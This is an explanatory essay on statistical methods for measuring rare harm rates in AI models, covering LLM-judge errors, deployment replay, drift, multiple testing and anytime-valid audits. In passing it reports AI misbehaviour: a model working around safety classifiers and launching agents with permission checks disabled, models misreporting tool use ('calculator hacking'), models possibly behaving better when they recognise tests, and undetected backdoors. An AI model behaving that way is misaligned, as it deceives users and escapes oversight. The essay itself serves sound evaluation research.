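The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks turned off. That limit, equal to 10 per 100,000, is more informative than "very rare". To compare the rate with another model's, however, a reader would also need the number of incidents and the number of completions for each model. With those counts, anyone could calculate the difference, the ratio and an interval, and test them against a margin of their own.

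## Errors that do not shrink as the sample grows

An LLM judge makes mistakes, but the tests and intervals so far treat every flagged response as harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless responses from the old model and 17 from the new one, perhaps because the new model more often quotes the offensive text that users ask about. Those 7 extra false alarms would account for the whole difference in the invented data, so the evaluator would get a p-value of 0.027 even if both models produced harmful responses at the same rate.

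A systematic error like this stays the same however many responses the evaluator collects. A bigger sample makes the test result more misleading, because the standard error shrinks while the estimate stays centered on the wrong rate. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level rejects equality when the model's true rate equals the reference rate and the judge adds only 2 false alarms per 100,000 responses.

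| Responses | Chance of rejecting equality |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 52% |
| 100,000,000 | over 99.9% |

A Bayes factor does not protect against errors by the judge. At 10 million responses and an observed rate of 107 per 100,000, the 50% prior gave odds of about a billion to one against equality, and the odds would be the same if the judge's errors had caused the excess.

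### How a judge can create or hide a difference

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the model's true harm rate is *p*, the judge will on average flag

$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

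When *p* is small, nearly all responses are harmless, so even a tiny false positive rate adds a lot to *q*. At a true harm rate of 0.1%, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces slightly more false alarms than correct flags.

If the judge makes the same mistakes with both models, its false alarms cancel out of the comparison, leaving the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. The comparison is biased when the judge's error rates differ between the models. If the new model's harmful replies are more blatant and the TPR rises from 0.90 to 0.97, the judge adds 7 flags per 100,000 at a true rate of 100 per 100,000. A fall in the TPR is more dangerous because it can hide a real increase in harmful replies. If the new model's harmful replies are subtler and the TPR falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the true rate can rise from 100 to 112.5 per 100,000 without changing the number of correct flags.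 The new model would then pass an equivalence test, and more data would make that result look more certain.

The GPT-5.5 card includes a misleading score. On the benchmark of difficult prompts, the score for hateful content fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5, so the apparent failure rate more than doubled. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content, and translating such text does not break its rules. Someone had to read the flagged responses to find this out, because the counts alone would not have shown it.

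### Correcting the test for the judge's mistakes

If people label some of the responses too, the evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates and allow for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build a test on this idea in *Noisy but Valid*. As in a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the model's true failure rate is at or above a limit. The test needs a large set of responses labelled by the judge and a small set labelled by both the judge and people.

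The evaluator first uses the small set to estimate the TPR and FPR, then converts the limit *p*₀ into the rate of flags that the judge would produce at that limit:

$$q_0 = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p_0$$

The observed rate of flags must fall below *q*₀ by more than chance would explain. Chance enters in three places, and the standard error adds up a variance for each:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{n} + p_0^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-p_0)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

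Here *n* is the number of judge-labelled responses, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labelled set. Only the first term shrinks as the judge labels more responses. At the 5% level, the model passes if its flag rate is below *q*₀ − 1.645 × *SE*.

Suppose the reference rate in the invented data is a limit of 100 truly harmful responses per 100,000. People have labelled 5,000 harmless and 100 harmful responses, and the judge's estimated error rates are a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1%. The converted limit is then 189.9 flags per 100,000, and the parts of the standard error are:

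| Source of error | Size, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Sampling of a million judged responses | 4.4 |
| Estimate of the TPR from 100 harmful responses | 3.0 |
| Estimate of the FPR from 5,000 harmless responses | 44.7 |
| Total | 45.0 |

The error from estimating the FPR is ten times the sampling error. An FPR of 0.1% means five false alarms in 5,000, and a second set of 5,000 could easily contain two or eight.

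If the evaluator takes the 1,070 flags in a million responses at face value, the model's rate is 2.21 standard errors above the limit. If the evaluator corrects for the judge's error rates and treats them as known exactly, the rate is 19 standard errors below the limit. Including the uncertainty in those error rates puts it 1.84 below, with a two-sided p-value of 0.065. In the one-sided version that Feng and colleagues use, the cutoff is 116 per 100,000 and the model passes at 107. But a single label among the 5,000 in the human-labelled set could reverse that verdict. If the judge had raised four false alarms in that set instead of five, the cutoff would have been 104 and the model would have failed.

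Reducing this calibration error to the size of the sampling error would take about 530,000 harmless responses labelled by humans, so an LLM judge with this FPR saves little human labour.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test has more power than simply having people count failures in the small set. With plenty of judged responses and a randomly drawn human-labelled set, it is

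$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{p_0^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{p} + \frac{(1-p_0)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-p}\right]$$

For a true rate close to the limit of 100 per 100,000, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 1.09, so the judge fails the condition. The evaluator would learn slightly more by ignoring the million judged responses and counting the harmful responses among the few thousand that people have labelled, although that count would be far too small to detect a 7% difference. At this harm rate and TPR, the FPR has to be below about 70 per 100,000 for the judge to help.

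The judge does better when failures are common. Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with failure rates from 1% to 50%, on two sets of human-labelled online comments, and on replies from a small language model that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. Over 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, the test kept the rate of wrongful passes close to the intended 5%. When the judge was good, the test had much more power than direct human labelling, but with the TPR at 0.95, it lost this advantage as the FPR rose to 50%. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's labels to make an estimate based on human labels more precise, usually had even more power. Feng and colleagues argue that their test is still useful for choosing a judge because it shows which of the judge's error rates is hurting performance.

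No method came close to the power of a test with perfectly known error rates, and a small human-labelled set can badly mislead. In one example, a classifier had a true error rate of 41% and should have failed a limit of 30%. The human-labelled set held 25 tweets, and by bad luck the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 that the classifier had labelled correctly. The estimated false positive rate of 53% raised the converted limit to 67%, so the classifier passed. With a different 25 tweets, the corrected test correctly failed the classifier, while the direct count wrongly passed it.

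Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. If the judge had raised no false alarms among the 5,000 harmless responses, the formula would treat the FPR as exactly zero, although by the rule of three it could be as high as 60 per 100,000. They suggest Clopper–Pearson limits for such cases. They also warn against using the same labels to choose the judge and to estimate its error rates, because a judge that did well on those labels by chance would then look better than it is.

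For rare harms, an evaluator can remove false alarms with less effort by having people read every flagged response, without knowing which model wrote it. The invented data contain only 1,070 flagged responses, plus about 1,000 more if the reference rate comes from the old model. Reading them does not reveal the harmful responses that the judge missed. At a TPR of 0.9, there would be roughly a hundred of those among almost a million unflagged responses, so a random check of 5,000 would probably find none. The evaluator could instead mix known harmful responses from each model into the set the judge grades and count how many it flags.

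### Replaying real conversations

Even a perfect judge can't correct for an evaluation that differs from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured the resulting error by forecasting harm rates before a model's release and comparing the forecasts with the rates in production.

The researchers drew random user messages from conversations with a deployed model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a new model write the next reply. The LLM judge then labelled each reply in 20 categories and, after the release, did the same for real conversations with the new model. The production samples, collected between August 2025 and March 2026, contained about 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The researchers excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's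 traffic.

Before looking at the GPT-5.4 results, they registered three hypotheses. The first was that replay would forecast the new rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The second was that replay would also beat forecasts based on OpenAI's benchmark of difficult prompts. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses.

To score a forecast *f* for a category with *K* flagged responses among *N*, they used the average negative log-likelihood:

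$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln f + (N-K)\ln(1-f)\right]$$

A forecast scores badly if it makes the observed count improbable, and in the long run the true rate is the best forecast. For each category, the test subtracted the rival forecast's score from replay's. If neither method is better, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore computed the average difference for every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours replay at least as much as the observed average does.

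| Version of the analysis | Replay beats "no change", p-value | Replay beats difficult prompts, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved forecasts, registered before seeing results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final analysis provides no support for the first hypothesis and weak support for the second. Williams and colleagues say that the 0.047 result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. One correction was to GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had miscopied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. A larger sample would not have revealed this mistake. An audit of production conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted, but that conclusion depends on the audit's assumed sensitivity.

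OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 60 forecasts of rare harms for three releases. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4.

| Category, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
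|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In the first row, lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted this almost exactly. The worst miss is in the last row, "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. With 700,000 conversations, the sampling error of the production rate is only about 2 per 100,000, so chance can't explain a gap of 33.5. Replay's errors on calculator hacking and fabricated facts outweighed its successes elsewhere, and without these two categories it would have scored better than "no change".

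Even the good forecast for sexual content was too low by 18 per 100,000, more than twice the excess of 7 per 100,000 in the invented data. A developer who compared a replayed rate with a production rate therefore could not attribute an excess that small to the model.

Replay predicts the direction of large changes more reliably than that of small ones. Williams and colleagues compared its predictions with those from the difficult prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. For the 13 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. For the 14 that changed by less, replay was right only 8 times, barely better than chance. Some of those rates hardly changed, so their direction was partly chance. A 7% rise would belong in this group of smaller changes.

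Replay also reduces the error that arises when a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, which makes its measured harm rate too low at any sample size. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but that possibility is less of a concern with replay.

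### One model, two rates

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own production conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between the replayed and production rates too large to be chance had to come from how they ran the replay. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own conversations with its replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of a change in what users ask.

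The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The full error for GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so its replayed and production rates differed at least eightfold. The same model produced both rates, but a test on these counts would have overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis of equal models.

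More ordinary categories show similar gaps. GPT-5.1's harassment rate was 70.4 per 100,000 responses in production, but its simulated rates in the study's two release comparisons were 38.6 and 34.2. The sampling error of the production rate is about 6 per 100,000, so these roughly twofold gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a sampling system that differed from the one serving real users, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a tool's response may depend on a web page that has changed or a file that no longer exists, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be risky. The team instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex. At first, a GPT-5.4-based discriminator mistook the imitation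 for the real session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the team gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access. GPT-5.4's replayed rates of misaligned behaviour then came close to its production rates. OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars, so a larger sample might still reveal a difference.

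Small technical choices also affect results outside OpenAI. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran the same automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with slightly different prompt formats, filters and numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across setups that a careful researcher might choose.

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warns of "significant biases" in some of its replay estimates and cites the gap between GPT-5.4's production and replayed rates as evidence. It adds that traffic, processing and grading change over time. It also suspects that removing personal details from conversations caused false positives for fabricated facts, which may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. If so, the apparent rise in fabricated facts with GPT-5.5 could be partly or wholly an artefact. This kind of error is the hardest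 to deal with because running both models through the same system doesn't remove it.

### Drift while the model stays the same

A production rate also changes over time. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates during each deployment and found that the typical variation under one model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. But for the categories that varied most, the biggest changes came with new models.

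Part of the weekly variation is chance. The 200,000 GPT-5 conversations cover about 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. At GPT-5's rate of 69.4 per 100,000 for sexual content, about ten cases occur each week, and a count of ten often becomes seven or thirteen the next week. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during the deployments, so users weren't always talking to exactly the same system, even when the weights were the same.

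The finding still undermines any comparison between the old model's average over several months and the new model's average over its first two weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably reduce the error. A developer can also calculate the old model's rate separately for each week. If those rates vary by more than sampling error can explain, the variation is a direct estimate of drift.

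### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't see a developer's traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

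Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to tools and multi-step tasks. This is to be expected because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

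More responses would not have improved the predictions much. At a harm rate of 100 per 100,000, the sampling error with 100,000 responses is only 10%, while the average prediction was wrong by a factor of more than two. Using conversations from today's users would improve the predictions far more than using a tenfold larger sample from WildChat.

The outsider's judge also has less information, because developers rarely publish a model's private reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

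Sheahan and Carroll also used an OpenAI judge to rank 15 models from four developers, and acknowledged that it might favour OpenAI's models. Switching to a different OpenAI judge reversed only 5 of the 105 pairwise comparisons. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge, but the switch would not reveal a preference that both judges share. A judge from another developer would be a better check.

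### Allowing for systematic error

An evaluator can estimate much of this error by running the old model twice and changing, between runs, whatever will differ in the real comparison, such as the week, the serving system or the source of the prompts. Both runs use the same weights, so the true difference is zero and any measured difference beyond sampling error is systematic.

Suppose a developer has done this five times, with a million responses in each run, and the differences were +8, −5, +4, −9 and +6 per 100,000. Their average is close to zero, so there is no constant bias to subtract. Their typical size, after removing the part due to sampling, is

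$$\hat b = \sqrt{\text{average of } d_i^2 - \text{average of } s_i^2} = \sqrt{44.4 - 20.0} \approx 5 \text{ per 100,000}$$

where *d*ᵢ is a difference and *s*ᵢ its standard error. The evaluator then widens the standard error in the real comparison:

$$SE_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \hat b^2}$$

The next table applies this to an observed rate of 107 per 100,000 against a fixed reference rate of 100.

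| Responses | Sampling error, per 100,000 | Total error, per 100,000 | P-value | BF₀₁, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 0.24 | 4.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.17 | 3.9 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.16 | 3.8 |

An excess of 7 never becomes significant, because the total error can't fall below 5. That minimum also prevents the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, because a p-value of 0.027 then can't give a Bayes factor above about 0.9 under the 50% prior.

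The same floor limits equivalence tests. For a million responses, it raises the smallest margin within which the data can establish equivalence from 12.4 to 16.8 per 100,000, and unlimited data at the same observed rate would lower that margin only to 15.2. Even if the observed rate matched the reference exactly, no sample could establish equivalence within a margin narrower than about 8 per 100,000. The developer therefore cannot establish equivalence within the earlier margin of 1 per 100,000 for dangerous drug doses, which seemed to need about 90 million responses, without improving the measurement.

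If evaluators have a firm upper limit on the systematic error, rather than just its typical size, they can widen the null hypothesis by that amount. For example, if the reference rate is 100 per 100,000 and the measurement can't be wrong by more than 5 per 100,000, the null hypothesis covers every rate from 95 to 105. An observed rate of 107 then gives a p-value of 0.27 with a million responses and 0.025 with 10 million, so a larger sample can still reveal a difference. The result is only as trustworthy as the limit, and five comparisons of a model with itself can't establish one.

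The evaluator should stop adding responses once systematic error dominates. A practical rule is to stop when the sampling error is a third of *b̂*, since the total error is then only about 5% above its floor:

$$n_{\text{stop}} = \frac{9\,p_0(1-p_0)}{\hat b^2}$$

With a *b̂* of 5 per 100,000, that is about 3.6 million responses. Beyond that point, money is better spent on human labels, a more faithful replay or a fresh set of prompts.

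For forecasts of production rates, the stopping point comes much sooner. If the errors follow a normal curve on the natural-log scale, a median error of a factor of 1.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6. The rule then gives a stopping point of about 25 harmful responses, or 25,000 responses in total at the example's rate. A replayed rate of 107 per 100,000 would be compatible with a production rate anywhere from about 33 to 350 per 100,000. This range is too narrow, because a 21-fold miss would be extremely unlikely under a normal curve.

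Five same-model comparisons also give only a rough estimate of the systematic error, because the differences above are compatible with any value from zero to about 16 per 100,000. A developer who repeats the comparison at every release will gradually improve the estimate.

Comparing a model with itself can't show how a new model's style will affect the judge's decisions, because the new model isn't in the comparison. Only human labels on both models' responses can show that. Comparing a model with itself also can't reveal mistakes common to both runs. If the judge always misses a certain kind of dangerous advice, the two runs will still agree. A new model may also come with new tools that change what people ask it to do, and replayed old conversations don't contain those requests.

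## Testing many harm categories and watching a deployed model over time

The invented data set covers one rule and one batch of responses. A real safety team usually checks many kinds of harm at once, as OpenAI did with its 20 categories, and keeps checking after release, so it runs many more tests, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Twenty categories

If nothing has changed in any of 20 categories and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

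$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction holds it to 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each category's p-value must be at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. It works even when the tests are correlated. Rauba and colleagues suggest it as a default for audits with many tests, and recommend larger samples to make up for the lost power. In the example, detecting a 10% rise with 80% power would take about 1.5 million responses instead of 0.78 million.

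Holm's method, from 1979, also holds the family-wise error rate to 5%, but it rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes others. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a looser standard in 1995 that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The evaluator finds the largest rank *k* at which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/20, and rejects equality for the categories with the *k* smallest p-values. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

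Suppose the invented data set comes from one of 20 harm categories and has the fifth-smallest p-value. The 14 categories not shown in the table have p-values above 0.08.

| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 (0.05/19) | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
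| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 (invented data) | 0.027 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

Without a correction, the evaluator would report changes in five categories. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. The change in the invented data category is not significant under any of the three corrections. Holm's method suits a public claim that a particular category has changed. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team deciding which categories to investigate, since a few wasted investigations do little harm.

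### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

For a severe harm, even Benjamini–Hochberg may be too strict. In the earlier example of dangerous drug doses, an excess of 7 per 100,000 cost $14 million a month. Tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 cuts the chance of detecting such an excess from about 60% to about 21%. If one release in a hundred has an excess of this size and a miss lasts a month, the lost power costs about $55,000 per release on average. The stricter threshold prevents a false alarm in fewer than 5% of evaluations, which saves less than $500 per evaluation on average if a human review costs $10,000.

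This argument depends on a false alarm leading only to a review. If an alarm automatically halts a release, each false one is far more disruptive, and reviewers who see too many may stop taking them seriously. A team can also divide the 5% unequally, for example by testing four grave categories at a significance level of 1% each and the other 16 at 0.0625% each.

A release rule that requires a model to pass a non-inferiority test in every category needs no correction for multiple testing. A model that is beyond the margin in any category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But good models often fail under this rule. With a million responses, a margin of 10% and a reference rate of 100 per 100,000 in each of 20 categories, an unchanged model passes each test about 94% of the time but passes all 20 only about 26%.

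### Why corrections fail when everything differs a little

Multiple-testing corrections limit how often true null hypotheses are rejected. When two models were trained separately, probably none of the 20 hypotheses of exact equality is true, so there are no false rejections to prevent.

Suppose every category's rate has risen from 100 to 101 per 100,000. With 100 million responses in each category, an uncorrected test would flag about 18 of the 20 categories, and a Bonferroni-corrected test about 11. With a billion responses in each, both tests would flag all 20, and the evaluator would learn nothing about which categories matter. The evaluator can avoid this problem by using a margin, for example by testing whether each rate exceeds the reference by more than 10%. None of the 20 would then be flagged except by chance, and a correction would be useful again because the null hypotheses can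 be true.

### Looking again as the data arrive

A deployed model produces new responses every day, and a dashboard can recalculate the p-value daily. If the team stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is much higher than 5%. The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm when the team collects data in several equal batches and tests all the data so far after each one.

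| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 52 | about 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance keeps growing towards 100%. Once the sample is a hundred times larger, the early responses have almost no weight in the total, so *z* is nearly independent of its earlier value and has a new 5% chance of crossing the threshold. An evaluator who checks the p-value continuously and never stops gets an unlimited number of these chances, and so is certain to reject a true null eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Naaman (2016), in *Almost sure hypothesis testing and a resolution of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, describes his falling significance level, mentioned earlier, as only somewhat robust to stopping when the result looks good.

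Testing each week's data separately is worse. Over a year, 52 independent tests at the 5% level give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the problem in a monitor that compares an LLM judge's scores with human labels. The monitor repeats a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window each time a new observation arrives, which Li describes as standard industry practice. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs with no change. In the runs with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

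If the team knows how many looks it will take, it can use a stricter threshold at each one. For ten equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 1.06% each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Such designs are often used in clinical trials but are less suited to a deployment with no fixed end.

### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

An e-value is the final wealth from a bet against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and the odds are set so that the expected final wealth is at most 1 if the null is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the null is false.

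To bet that the harm rate is 107 per 100,000 instead of 100, the evaluator multiplies the wealth by 1.07 after each harmful response and by about 0.99993 after each harmless one. These factors are the probabilities of the response under the alternative rate, *p*₁, divided by those under the null. If the null is true, the expected factor is

$$p_0\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_0)\cdot\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} = 1$$

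so the bet is fair. The running wealth is an e-process, meaning that its expected value is at most 1 under the null whenever the evaluator chooses to stop. Ville's inequality then limits how often it can become large:

$$P\left(\text{wealth ever reaches } \frac{1}{\alpha} \;\Big|\; H_0\right) \le \alpha$$

When the null is true, the bets are fair, so the evaluators' average wealth cannot exceed 1. At most one evaluator in 20 can therefore reach a wealth of 20, because if more did and stopped betting there, the average would exceed 1.

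A Bayes factor against a sharp null, 1/BF₀₁, averages such bets over the prior, so the same limit applies. If the rates are exactly equal, the probability that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator looks. This limit holds only if the evaluator chooses the prior in advance.

No prior reaches 20 on the invented data, since even the best-chosen alternative gives only 11.6. An evaluator who planned a single test at a million responses can reject equality with a p-value of 0.027, but an evaluator who was watching the count and free to stop at any time cannot reject it.

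That freedom requires stronger evidence. At a million responses, the Bayes factor reaches 20 at about 1,100 harmful responses with the 10% prior and about 1,110 with the 50% prior, whereas a single planned test needs only 1,062. If the observed rate stayed at 107 per 100,000, the Bayes factor would reach 20 after about 2 million responses with the 10% prior and 2.6 million with the 50% prior.

An evaluator who can't decide between two priors can average the two Bayes factors. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is an e-value, even if they depend on one another, and that the average needs no correction for multiple tests. But if the average over 20 categories reaches 20, this shows only that the rate has changed in at least one of them. To identify a particular category while keeping the family-wise error rate at 5%, the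 evaluator needs an e-value of 400 for that category, as with a Bonferroni correction.

Ville's inequality limits only the chance of false evidence against the null. An evaluator who stops when the Bayes factor favours equality by 20 to 1 can't use it to claim a 5% error rate, because a small real difference can easily produce such a result.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. At each look, it contains every rate that the e-process for that rate has not yet rejected. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true rate, whereas for an ordinary 95% interval that probability applies to only one look. For the invented data and a prior with a standard deviation of 10 per 100,000, the interval at a million responses is about 97 to 117 per 100,000, compared with 101 to 113 for the ordinary interval. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes this way to evaluate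 language models one example at a time, stopping when the interval is narrow enough.

Zhou and colleagues go further and let the auditor choose the next test case based on earlier results. They test whether the model performs below a stated threshold on any sufficiently large group of prompts, sometimes reaching a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Such an audit can't estimate an average harm rate, because the auditor looks for difficult cases, but it could complement a count of ordinary responses, which may miss a severe weakness on an uncommon subject.

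### An audit with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to the comparison of an old and a new model. Both answer the same stream of prompts, and a scoring function rates each response between 0 and 1. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier batches which scores distinguish the models, and bets on the next batch. If the scores are *b* and *b*′, each prompt multiplies the wealth by

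$$\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference the auditor will accept between the two score distributions. The test measures this difference as the largest gap between any permitted network's average outputs on the two distributions. If the gap is at most ε, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The test rejects when the wealth reaches 20. Setting ε to zero tests whether the two distributions are exactly equal.

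In the first experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. They scored toxicity with an automated classifier. For Llama 3 8B, the exact test detected nearly 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

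They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, which made its responses more toxic. They used a strict tolerance of 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, such as temperature. With 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five changes at low tolerances, and its detection rate fell as the tolerance approached the true distance. Training on tasks such as converting code to text and detecting stereotypes produced the most toxic version, which was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

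Richter and colleagues also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, after every batch. For two of the three models, it raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs, while the betting test's false alarm rate never exceeded 4.2%. Each model had only 24 runs, so these rates amount to two false alarms against at most one. Ville's inequality is therefore a much stronger reason to prefer the betting test than this comparison.

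The test cannot realistically detect a difference in the rate of a rare harm within a few hundred or thousand prompts. When outputs are labeled only as harmful or not, the distance the test measures is always smaller than the difference in harm rates, so a tolerance of 0.0038 would allow a difference of more than 380 per 100,000. Even with zero tolerance and the best possible bet, distinguishing 107 from 100 per 100,000 would typically take about 2.5 million prompts for each model if the two models never failed on the same prompt.

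The tolerance is also hard to set, because some estimated distances kept rising as the researchers added data. The test can't use different tolerances for different behaviours, so Richter and colleagues suggest running parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction. They warn that the test may miss isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present.

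### Silent changes behind an interface

Customers and outside auditors usually reach a model through a provider's interface and may not know when the provider changes it. Exact equality is a credible hypothesis in this setting, since the provider may have changed nothing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states the hypothesis that the model's parameters are the same now as at the start.

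*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to check a model for changes. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages over two sets of requests. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They estimate that hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year.

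Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The combined tracking time was 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours. If nothing had changed, hourly tests at the 5% level would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. The researchers instead required the test statistic to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. No provider confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown.

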